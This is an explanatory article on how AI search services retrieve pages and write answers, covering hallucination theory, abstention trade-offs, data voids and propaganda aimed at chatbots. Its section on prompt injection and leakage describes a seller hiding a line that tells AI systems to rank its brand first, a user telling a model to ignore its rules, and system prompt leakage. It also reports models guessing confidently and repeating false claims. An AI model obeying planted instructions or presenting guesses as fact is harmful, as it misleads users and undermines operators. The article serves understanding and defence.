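# Hallucination and prompt injection in search-integrated language models

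## How a language model answers from web search

In AI search, a language model retrieves web pages and writes an answer from them, usually with citations. Examples include Perplexity, Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, OpenAI's ChatGPT search, and Microsoft's Copilot. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It learns to do this from a very large body of writing, and without a search engine it has only that training to draw on.

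A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages for the user to read. AI search also generates an answer from those pages, so it can fail in ways that a list of links cannot. The answer may contain claims that are false or that its sources do not support, stated in the same confident tone as the rest. The model may also disclose instructions that the company running the service meant to hide, or follow instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page.

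### The services in late 2026

Google has the widest reach. Its AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results, whether or not the user wanted one. AI Mode, which has its own tab in Google Search, replaces the ranked list with generated prose and accepts follow-up questions (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). In May 2026, Google's chief executive said that AI Overviews reached more than 2.5 billion people a month and AI Mode more than 1 billion (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). Many people seem to use AI Mode only occasionally, since it made up only 6.8% of searches in October data from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

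Google is merging AI Overviews and AI Mode. In July, Pichai (2026) described them as one search experience in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Kerns (2026) reported in *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* that by late August some overviews on desktop opened fully expanded, with a box for follow-up questions that leads into AI Mode. On the October earnings call, Pichai said that traditional Search was joining the merger and that AI Mode queries were about three times as long as traditional ones, according to Kanchwala in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*. Google tells site owners in *AI features and your website* that AI Overviews and AI Mode may use different models and techniques, so the same question can still produce different answers.

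In a chatbot, the user opens a conversation, and web search is one of the tools the model can use. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October. Rijo also cites estimates from the measurement firm Comscore that ChatGPT's share of US prompts across seven assistants fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its panel sizes, and neither set of figures shows how many conversations involve a web search.

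### When an AI Overview appears

Most Google searches in the best available sample produced no AI Overview. Google shows one only when its systems judge that it adds something to the ordinary results, and it does not publish the criteria. To measure when overviews appear, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending queries through Google between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They searched from a single location in the United States and used a fresh browser profile for each query so that search history could not affect the results.

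An overview appeared for 13.7% of the queries. The rate was 64.7% for queries phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Questions beginning with "why" triggered one 73.4% of the time, and questions beginning with "who" 47.9%. Longer queries also triggered overviews more often, with a rate of 3.4% for two-word queries and 58.1% for those with six words or more. By topic, the rate ranged from 3.5% for beauty and fashion to 46.1% for hobbies and leisure. The 7.5% rate for politics fits Google's stated caution on sensitive subjects, but the rate for health was 26.6%.

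The 13.7% rate is a poor guide to Google searches in general because the sample held only trending US queries, and just over half of them concerned sport, where the rate was 9.8%. The rates for questions and for long queries are probably more useful to an ordinary user. The same query may also produce an overview on one attempt and not on the next. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (Sielinski, 2026) cites earlier work that found a 33% inconsistency rate.

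### One question, step by step

*Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, Google's May 2026 guide for site owners, uses the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. A system has to go through something like the steps below to answer that question. Real systems often run some of these steps together or repeat them, and no company publishes its full design.

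**Deciding whether to search.** The system uses the question and any earlier conversation to decide whether to search. In a chatbot, the model often makes this decision, and it searches by writing a request to a search tool instead of beginning its answer. Google Search looks up results in any case, so it only has to decide whether to place a generated overview above them. The lawn question is likely to get one, since 84.3% of queries beginning with "how" produced an overview in Xu and colleagues' sample.

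**Rewriting the question.** The model turns the user's question into several search queries, which the system runs at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out. For a question about a weedy lawn, its guide lists three queries the model might generate, about the best herbicides, removing weeds without chemicals, and preventing weeds. In a conversation, the model also has to fill in what the user left out. If the user next asks "will it hurt my dog?", the model has to turn that into a query about lawn herbicide and dogs before a search engine can do much with it.

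**Retrieving and ranking.** The search system takes the queries and returns a ranked set of pages or passages. Google says that it uses its ordinary ranking systems and index for this, and a page must be eligible to appear in normal results before an overview can link to it. Fan-out can also draw on Google's shopping and finance data, according to Search Engine Journal's *Query Fan-Out Technique in AI Mode*. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the sites cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Fan-out would explain at least part of that gap, since a page that ranks well for "remove weeds without chemicals" may not rank well for the question the user typed.

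**Extracting the text.** A web page is a file of code in which menus, advertisements and comments surround the main content. Software converts the file to plain text, often keeping only the passages relevant to the query. This removes much of what a human reader uses to judge a page, so a university's lawn-care advice and a joke in a gardening forum both reach the model as a few lines of prose. Extraction can also keep text that the page's author has hidden from human visitors, for instance by making it the same colour as the background.

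**Assembling the context.** The context is all the text the model can read when it writes its answer. It usually begins with the system prompt, which contains standing instructions from the operator, the company that runs the service. Users do not usually see these instructions. For the lawn question, the system prompt might tell the model to keep the answer short, cite a page for each recommendation and warn about toxic products. The user's question comes next, followed by the extracted passages, each with a label that identifies its page. Space is limited, so the system also has to choose what to leave out.

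**Writing the answer.** The model reads the context and produces an answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the system picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. Sielinski, who works for the company IQRush, submitted the same 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google Gemini, once a day for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The cited sites changed from run to run while the pages themselves mostly stayed the same, so the search services caused the changes. A screenshot of one bad answer is therefore weak evidence of how often a service gets that question wrong.

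**Attaching citations.** This step takes the draft and the labelled passages and produces an answer with links. Some systems have the model write the source labels as it composes each sentence, while others match sentences to passages afterwards. The median overview in Xu and colleagues' sample had eight references, some with a fragment in the link that points to a particular passage. A link shows that the system associated a page with a statement, but a user can check whether the page supports the statement only by opening it.

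### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the text of third-party web pages as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, and training teaches the model to give the operator's instructions more weight than text from a web page. But this is a tendency learned from examples, and no separate mechanism inside the model enforces the ranking. Well-built database software, by contrast, keeps commands and data separate, so if a customer types a command into the surname field, the database stores it as a surname instead of running it.

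The mixing causes plain errors as well as security problems. When the model writes about herbicides, it draws on both the passages in its context and what it learned in training, and a reader can't tell from the finished sentence which one supplied the dose. The model can also combine a product from one page with safety advice from another. Security problems arise because "apply in early spring" and "cite a page for each recommendation" are both instructions in ordinary English. The model should report the first as gardening advice and follow the second, and it has to distinguish them by position, markers and meaning.

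### Two senses of hallucination

Hallucination is the usual word for false or unsupported content that a model presents as fact. It covers two faults that can occur separately.

A factual error is a false statement about the world, regardless of what the cited page says. Suppose a gardening blog claims that vinegar kills weeds without harming grass, when in fact it damages grass too. If the lawn answer repeats the claim and links to the blog, the citation is faithful but the answer contains a factual error.

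An unsupported claim is one that the cited pages do not back, whether or not it is true. For example, a model might correctly write that crabgrass dies at the first hard frost but link to a page that only compares lawnmowers.

A claim can also have both faults. Xu and colleagues give the example of an overview that described Artemis II, the crewed Moon mission of April 2026, as orbiting the Moon, although its cited source explained that the craft would loop around without entering lunar orbit. Their main result, that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of claims, measures only support, so the vinegar sentence would not count as an error. Anyone comparing hallucination rates from different studies first has to check which fault each study counted.

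Citation quality has two measures. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that are fully supported by their citations, and citation precision is the share of its citations that support the statement they are attached to. If the lawn answer makes ten statements and its links fully support seven, recall is 70%. If it has eight links and six support the sentence they follow, precision is 75%. An answer that wrongly recommends vinegar could still score 100% on both, because they measure whether the cited pages support the answer, not whether those pages are correct.

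The model can also abstain, either by declining to answer or by saying that the answer is not known. Abstaining is right when the retrieved pages do not settle the question, but unhelpful when they do. A service can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions.

### Prompt injection and leakage

Direct prompt injection is text that the user types to make the model disregard its operator's instructions. The person asking about weeds might also tell the model to ignore any rule about warnings. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places instructions in a web page or other outside content that the model reads while serving a user. A herbicide seller could use a line on its product page to tell AI systems to rank its brand first, and the user may never learn that the line exists. Researchers measure both with the attack success rate, which for planted instructions is the share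 of attempts in which the model follows the instruction.

System prompt leakage is the disclosure of the hidden system prompt in the model's output. The system prompt is in the context with everything else, so the model can copy it as easily as any other text there. Direct injection often causes the leak, as happened with Microsoft's Bing chatbot within days of its launch in February 2023.

### Where each failure enters

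| Step | What can go wrong with the lawn question | Resulting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The model answers from training alone and recommends a product since withdrawn from sale | Factual error, with no source to check |
| Rewriting the question | A query drops the word "lawn" and brings back advice on clearing a driveway | Factual error: the advice is right for gravel and wrong for grass |
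| Retrieving and ranking | The vinegar blog ranks near the top | Factual error with a faithful citation |
| Extracting the text | The seller's hidden line survives as plain text | Entry point for indirect prompt injection |
| Assembling the context | The user's request to ignore the rules lands beside the rules | Entry point for direct prompt injection |
| Writing the answer | The model supplies a dose that no passage gives, favours the seller's brand or prints the system prompt | Unsupported claim, successful injection or leakage |
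| Attaching citations | The crabgrass sentence gets a link to the lawnmower page | Unsupported claim, though a true one |

A safeguard at one step can easily miss a problem introduced at another. Software that compares each sentence with its cited page would catch the lawnmower link but miss the vinegar. It would probably also miss the seller's brand, since the seller's own page says the product is the best.

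## Why answers can be false even when the model can search

Search gives a language model facts it did not learn in training, but the model can still guess when it lacks the facts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. In an early public example, Google's Bard chatbot made a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope in its launch advertisement in February 2023.

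### Why training produces guesses

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate a large body of text, and the result is called a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and make fewer false statements. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argue that both stages contribute to hallucination, by which they mean plausible factual errors.

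Their argument about pretraining links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test set in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. A base model assigns a probability to every statement, so it can serve as a classifier: statements above a certain probability count as valid, and the rest count as errors. If this classifier makes many mistakes, the model must also write many errors:

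err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the base model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of the test set that the classifier gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid").
- |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. The classifier's cut-off is a probability of 1/|E|.
- δ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the total that the training text gives them.

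The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. When the classifier accepts an error, the model gives that error a probability above the cut-off of 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all errors, the model writes one of them at least a tenth of the time. When the classifier rejects valid statements that make up some share of the training text, the model must put the same share of its own probability, to within δ, below the cut-off. Valid statements below the cut-off can have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|, so errors account for the rest. The factor of 2 appears because each kind of statement fills only half of the test set.

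A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If the classifier gets 10% of birthday statements wrong, the model's rate of wrong birthdays is at least 19.5% minus δ. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model that gave its likelier statements too much or too little total probability could improve its training score simply by rescaling those probabilities.

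Some facts, such as birthdays, are hard to classify because they follow no pattern. Einstein's birthday appears in many documents, but an ordinary person's may appear once, in an obituary, or never. Kalai and colleagues estimate the share of facts missing from the training data with the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. The idea comes from Alan Turing. If 20 of a birdwatcher's 100 sightings are of species seen only once, the chance that the next sighting is a new species is about 20%. Likewise, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

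The full bound subtracts δ and two other corrections from the singleton rate. One of these is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N for N training examples, which is about 12 percentage points for a million examples and half a point for a billion. The bound is therefore weak for small collections of text.

The theory has other limits. It assumes training text without errors, and the errors in real text would probably make hallucination worse. It also covers only base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, though its δ would be large because it would no longer match the training text. The work also builds on an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, and *Innovation* (2026) notes a problem with how that framework defines a "fact". The definition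 covers anything that the source documents can contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, even if it is true.

Lack of knowledge is only one cause of errors. DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that a web search would not have helped with, and it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step before it answers, spelled out the word and counted one.

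### Why grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but most tests don't reward it for doing so. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks marked answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Under that rule, abstaining scores 0, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score.

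"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that each question state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). A guess with a 60% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. Answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above t.

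| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | 0.5 |

Right-or-wrong grading still rewards a model for guessing when its search doesn't find a clear answer. But this is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it guessed less. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

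Stating a threshold may also do little by itself. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). With the threshold t at 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. But with that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the abstention rate by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have increased it. The models were responding to the option to abstain and mostly ignoring the threshold. Larger models do somewhat better. Moon cites a test by Kalai's group in which four frontier models did abstain more as t rose, although at 0.75 and 0.9 they all scored worse than a model that never answers.

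### When the model does not search

When a chatbot's model decides whether to search, it has to estimate, before reading any sources, whether it can answer correctly without them. If it wrongly estimates that it can, it may skip the search and give a false answer.

*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) measured how much worse models perform without search. The researchers wrote questions about the video game Minecraft from its fan-written wiki. The wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025 contained the answers to 700 of them. Another 300 were about features that got their own pages only later. The models could search only the older pages, so the right response to these 300 was to say that the answer was not available. The researchers tested 27 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, for a total of 40 configurations.

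Without a search, the models scored 24.3% on the answerable questions and abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable ones. One search that returned five passages raised these figures to 68.5% and 56.4%. For example, one unanswerable question was how many armour points copper horse armour gives a horse. The correct figure is 4, but Llama 3.3 70B answered 8 without a search and abstained with one. The experiment turned search on or off for every question, so it does not measure how often a chatbot that can choose whether to search makes the wrong choice.

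### Pages that are relevant but do not contain the answer

A search can find pages on the right subject that still do not answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A page that explains broken links is highly relevant, but it does not name the laboratory.

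In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2024) call the context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer, and insufficient if the information is missing, incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. A page with a wrong answer can count as sufficient, because the test is only whether the pages answer the question. People first labeled 115 difficult pairs of questions and contexts. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels matched theirs 93% of the time, so the researchers used it to label about 1,450 more questions from three benchmarks. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the questions in FreshQA, where people had picked the source pages, but for only 44.6% in Musique, whose questions require combining several facts.

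They then gave the models the questions and contexts and sorted the replies into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. The results for the 115 human-labelled questions, in per cent, were:

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
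| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 | 4.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 73.1 | 19.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

Only 52 of these questions had insufficient context, so one answer changes a model's result for that group by about 2 percentage points. Still, every model gave wrong answers more often when the context was insufficient. Every model also made some mistakes when the context was sufficient, and better retrieval alone would not fix those.

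Models may give more wrong answers with incomplete context than with none. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the higher one covers only the questions for which retrieval had failed, and those may be harder. Across all questions, retrieval also lowered the abstention rate, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Part of that drop is welcome, because the retrieved pages often supplied the answer.

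This seems to contradict the Minecraft result, where searching made models abstain more. One reason for the difference is that Thakur and colleagues counted abstentions only on questions that could not be answered from the available pages, whereas all of Joren and colleagues' questions had answers. The content of the pages probably matters too. *CLADE* (2026) compares pages that do not mention the answer at all with pages that give only its broader category, such as "bacterial pneumonia" instead of a specific type. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, pages without any mention raised abstention by 28.5 points compared with having no page, while pages with the category raised it by only 14.7 points. Qwen2.5-7B abstained on 83.8% of questions when the page did not mention the answer and 55.3% when it gave the category, and many of the extra answers were wrong. In the pneumonia example,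 all five models tested chose a specific type instead of abstaining.

This second situation is probably common in AI search, since search engines rank pages by how well they match the query. A search for which herbicide kills crabgrass may return a page that recommends "a selective herbicide" and names no product. The model then has to answer without adding a name that the page doesn't give.

### Conflicts between a page and what the model learned

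A retrieved page may contradict what the model learned in training, and no simple rule determines which it should rely on. For news that a herbicide left the market last month, the model should rely on the page, because the training data are older. But it should rely on its training when the page is the gardening blog that recommends vinegar.

Misleading search results can lead a model to answer falsely even when it has been explicitly told to abstain if unsure. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models with this instruction. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the retrieved text lacked the answer. When the text included a fluent passage supporting a wrong answer, they answered between 13.6% and 74.3%, depending on the model. Of those answers, 63% repeated the false name in the passage and 3% were correct.

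A model can also make the opposite error and stick with an earlier answer that the pages do not support. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave models their own wrong answers as suggestions, along with on-topic text that did not settle the question. When the models gave a definite answer, they repeated the mistake 58.6% of the time if the suggestion was tentative and 81.8% if it was confident. When the text contained part of the evidence, these rates fell to 29.5% and 53.2%. This could matter in a long conversation, where the model's earlier answers are still in the context when new search results arrive.

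Retrieved pages can also contradict each other. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 noticed the contradiction in every such task and abstained, while many other models relied on one source without checking it against the rest.

### Outdated pages, similar names and false premises

An outdated page can look as complete as a current one. The United States has required food labels to declare nine allergens since 2023, when it added sesame. A page from 2022 that lists eight would still pass a check for sufficient context, because its answer is clear and appears complete. To catch the error, the model would have to check the page's date, which text extraction may have removed.

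Old pages can also lead a model to deny that something new exists. When asked about copper horse armour, Qwen3 32B replied that it was "not a recognized item in the game" and would give 0 armour points. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because a search of old pages cannot show that something does not exist today. Gemma 4 31B handled the same gap correctly by replying that the retrieved text listed only other kinds of armour and did not contain the answer.

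Step-by-step reasoning made such denials more common. In tests of 13 models without retrieval, turning it on significantly reduced honest admissions of ignorance in eight and increased them in none. With retrieval, the effect varied by model. The prompt included no warning that the game might have changed since the models were trained, and a product that gives its model today's date might do better.

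Similar names cause another kind of mix-up. Joren and colleagues give the example of a question about which sport Mia plays, where one page describes a basketball player named Mia from New York and another describes a volleyball player named Mia from California. A good answer would describe both. A model may instead pick one, or merge the two into a sentence that combines facts about different people. A Munich court has dealt with an AI answer that confused companies in this way. A model can also substitute one thing for another when only one of the names is in the pages, as Qwen3 32B did when it went on to offer the figure for golden horse armour.

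A question can also contain a false assumption. Someone who asks when to spray vinegar so that the lawn survives has assumed that the lawn can survive it. Search tends to reinforce the mistake, because the query will bring up pages about spraying vinegar on lawns. The model should correct the assumption instead of naming a month, and *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) treats such a correction as a form of abstention. The opposite risk is that the model "corrects" an assumption that is true, as it did in the horse armour case. Before correcting an assumption, the model therefore needs evidence against it, not just a lack of evidence for it.

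### What a second search gains and costs

If the first search doesn't find enough information, a system can search again. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product that does this. One component drafts an answer, and another compares the draft and the retrieved passages with the question, identifies what is missing and triggers a new search for it. For example, if a user asks which of the two most-watched television finales ran longer, a basic system might find the viewing figures but not the running times. The second component triggers a search for the running times, and the system then finds that the finale of *M\*A\*S\*H* ran 52 minutes longer than that of *Cheers*.

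Google reports that the system was up to 34% more accurate than a standard one, and that it correctly answered 90.1% of 824 such questions when it also had to choose among four document collections. Google was testing its own product, and it did not report how many of the remaining replies were wrong answers and how many were abstentions.

More searching can make models less likely to abstain when the pages don't contain the answer. Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval. The score on answerable questions rose only slightly, from 68.5% to 69.3%, but correct abstention fell from 56.4% to 46.4%. Over their 1,000 questions, that is about six more correct answers and 30 more cases in which a model failed to abstain. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it found a passage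 about Magma Cubes and answered from that.

The extra rounds may have lowered correct abstention because they added text to the context, rather than because the model searched repeatedly. Doubling the passages from five to ten in a single search lowered it too. The extra rounds also used a prompt about whether the passages were enough to answer, not whether the model should answer at all. A second search is probably worthwhile when the answer is likely to be on the web, but the system needs some way to stop if that search also fails.

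### What abstention gains and costs

Developers can train models to abstain more, but the models then withhold answers they could have given. Thakur and colleagues tested Trust-Align 3B, a version of Qwen2.5-3B trained to abstain. It correctly abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original model, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. None of the three abstention-trained models in the study beat the best trade-off available from ordinary models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) acknowledges the same trade-off for its own training method.

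Training a model to say "I don't know" when its context is insufficient can also make it abstain less and answer wrongly more often. Joren and colleagues trained the small model Mistral 3 7B on 2,000 examples from Musique. They changed the answer to "I don't know" in 400 examples where the context was insufficient. After training, the model abstained on 2.2% of test questions, down from 11.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%.

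Separate software, rather than the model, can decide whether to answer. Models often answer correctly even when the context is insufficient, either from training or because the page fills in one missing step, so abstaining every time would lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues therefore combined a sufficiency check with the model's estimate of its confidence to predict which answers were wrong. An operator can then choose how many questions to answer. For the same number of answers, this improved accuracy by up to 10 percentage points over using confidence alone, though it made no difference in one test. The cut-off may need resetting for each kind of question. When Moon set a similar external threshold using one collection of trivia questions and applied it to another, it did worse at t = 0.75 than giving the model the option to say "I abstain".

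Thakur and colleagues found no significant link between correct abstention and a model's size or release date. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight recent models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science that included an option to abstain. In this test, abstention depended much more on the model than on whether a correct answer was available. When the correct answer was among the options, abstention ranged from 0% for ChatGPT 5.6 Terra to 63% for ChatGPT Astra. Replacing the correct answer with a wrong one raised abstention by only about 5 percentage points on average.

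*EarthRecord* (2026) allows a closer look at the trade-off, although its questions concern satellite images and the models used image and map tools instead of web search. Ten models, most of those tested, abstained in at least 30 of 36 attempts at questions that the evidence could not settle. But some also gave up on questions they could have answered, often after two or three tool calls and without opening an image. Each model had three attempts at each of 41 questions that required a map. The reported rates imply that GPT-6 Astra gave 50 correct answers and one wrong answer, and abstained 72 times, while GPT-6 Sol gave 88 correct answers and 25 wrong answers, and abstained 10 times.

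Under right-or-wrong grading, GPT-6 Sol averages 0.72 and GPT-6 Astra 0.41. With Kalai and colleagues' penalty for wrong answers at t = 0.75, GPT-6 Astra leads by 0.38 to 0.11. The two would tie if a wrong answer lost about 1.6 times as many points as a correct one gained. A user would probably prefer GPT-6 Sol's record when looking up the name of a film and GPT-6 Astra's when looking up the dose of a herbicide.

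## When the web pages themselves are false or misleading

An AI answer can report its source accurately and still be false, as with the gardening blog's advice about vinegar. This can happen even when the page contains no hidden instructions. The page may be a joke, propaganda, an advertisement or text that another language model wrote. It may also be true but answer a slightly different question.

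### Jokes read as advice

Google launched AI Overviews across the United States in May 2024, and within days people were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One overview suggested mixing glue into pizza sauce so that the cheese would stick, an idea from a joke posted on the forum site Reddit about 11 years earlier. Another recommended eating at least one small rock a day, advice that came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion.

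Human readers recognise The Onion by its name and its other headlines, but text extraction can remove both. The rock article was also harder to recognise than most satire because a company that makes geological software had republished it on its own site. Google responded by restricting satire and forum posts in overviews, and models have improved a great deal since, but Google's explanation of the error still matters. Hardly anyone had ever asked how many rocks to eat, so very few serious pages answered the question.

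### How a few pages can decide an answer

A search system gives the model the best matches it finds, even when they are poor. Suppose it returns five passages. If the question is how often to water a lawn, thousands of gardening pages match, and a joke might be one of the five results. If the question is about a lawn disease that somebody invented last week, the inventor's pages may be the only matches, so all five passages can come from them and agree with each other.

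Researchers call such a gap in reliable coverage a data void. The model should abstain, but a test for sufficient context would not lead it to, because the invented pages do contain an answer.

Repetition can make the problem worse. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) suggests that chatbots treat claims as more reliable when they appear more often. NewsGuard, which rates news sites and tracks false claims, inferred this from the chatbots' answers and did not test it by varying how often a claim appeared.

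Breaking news creates a temporary void of reliable information, because rumours spread before anyone has checked them. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, social media users claimed that flight-tracking data showed a Chinese military cargo plane flying secretly into Iran. Talbot and Olson (2025) report in *AI False Claims Monitor* that NewsGuard checked the flight numbers and found that none of those flights had entered Iranian airspace. The airline, Cargolux, also denied the story. Six days after the claim first appeared, six of 11 chatbots repeated it as fact.

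In this case, the Telegraph and the Australian site News.com.au were among the sites that had carried the claim. NewsGuard itself gave News.com.au its top reliability score of 100, so a filter that admitted only reputable publishers would have let the story through.

### Propaganda aimed at AI systems

Some propagandists appear to publish more for machines than for people. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, republishes material from Russian state media and influencers. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the network had about 150 sites in March 2025, and the American Sunlight Project had warned that it seemed designed to influence chatbots. By December, NewsGuard's *Two Data Filters Appear Able to Protect LLMs from Russian ‘Infection’* (2025) reported more than 200 sites and an estimated 3.6 million articles a year, or about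 18,000 for each false claim.

LLM grooming is the practice of publishing falsehoods in bulk so that they reach a model's training data or its search results. Researchers disagree about how well it works. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's claims in 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a rate of 5%. They also criticised NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure questions, and mixing answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

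Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2 on 22 April 2025. They asked each chatbot every question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 supported a false claim. Gemini did so most often, in 13.5% of its answers, and was the least consistent when asked the same question again.

Another 8% of the answers (34) cited a Pravda site, but only four used the link to support a false claim. Of the other 30, about two thirds warned that the claim was unverified or came from known disinformation outlets. The rest presented the site as one of several conflicting sources, which gives propaganda more credibility than it deserves.

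All 34 citations appeared in answers to narrow questions. NewsGuard wrote some of these questions, and the researchers wrote the others to match stories found only on Pravda sites, such as details about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. The three questions about well-known, widely debunked claims produced no such citations. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that a shortage of reliable pages explains the citations better than grooming does.

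However, the two explanations are hard to separate, because an operation that invents a story nobody else has covered creates a data void and fills it at the same time. Alyukov and colleagues accept that voids can be artificial. Their results are better evidence that the network had not changed what chatbots say on well-covered subjects. For an ordinary user, the risk is therefore concentrated in questions about obscure names, places and figures.

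Publishing corrections may help models reject false claims. *Fact-Checks Can Help Inoculate LLMs Against Disinformation* covers 2,268 responses from four frontier models to 63 fabrications from eight influence operations. The models repeated the disinformation in only 3% of responses, but another 16% left it unclear whether the claim was true. Models rejected 93% of fabrications that a certified fact-checking organisation had debunked and 76% of the others. They also used the vocabulary of corrections that were available when they were trained, so the benefit may come partly from training, not only from search.

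Fact-checkers, though, tend to choose claims that are already spreading widely rather than choosing at random, and those claims may also attract other good coverage. Corrections also don't always work. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models gave misinformation about fake content and false claims both before and after the charity had written about them.

### NewsGuard's audits

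NewsGuard's regular audits are the longest-running measure of how often chatbots repeat false news claims. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* describes testing every chatbot in each round on ten false claims from the company's catalogue, with three prompts per claim. The first prompt asks a neutral question, the second assumes the claim is true, and the third is designed to elicit misinformation, sometimes with instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Analysts mark each chatbot's 30 answers as debunks, non-responses or misinformation. An answer that repeats the claim with only a caveat urging caution counts as misinformation.

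NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of chatbot answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025, while non-responses fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard's explanation is that chatbots gained web search and stopped declining questions about the news, so they began to draw on unreliable pages.

| Round | Repeated the false claim | Did not answer | Debunked it |
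|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
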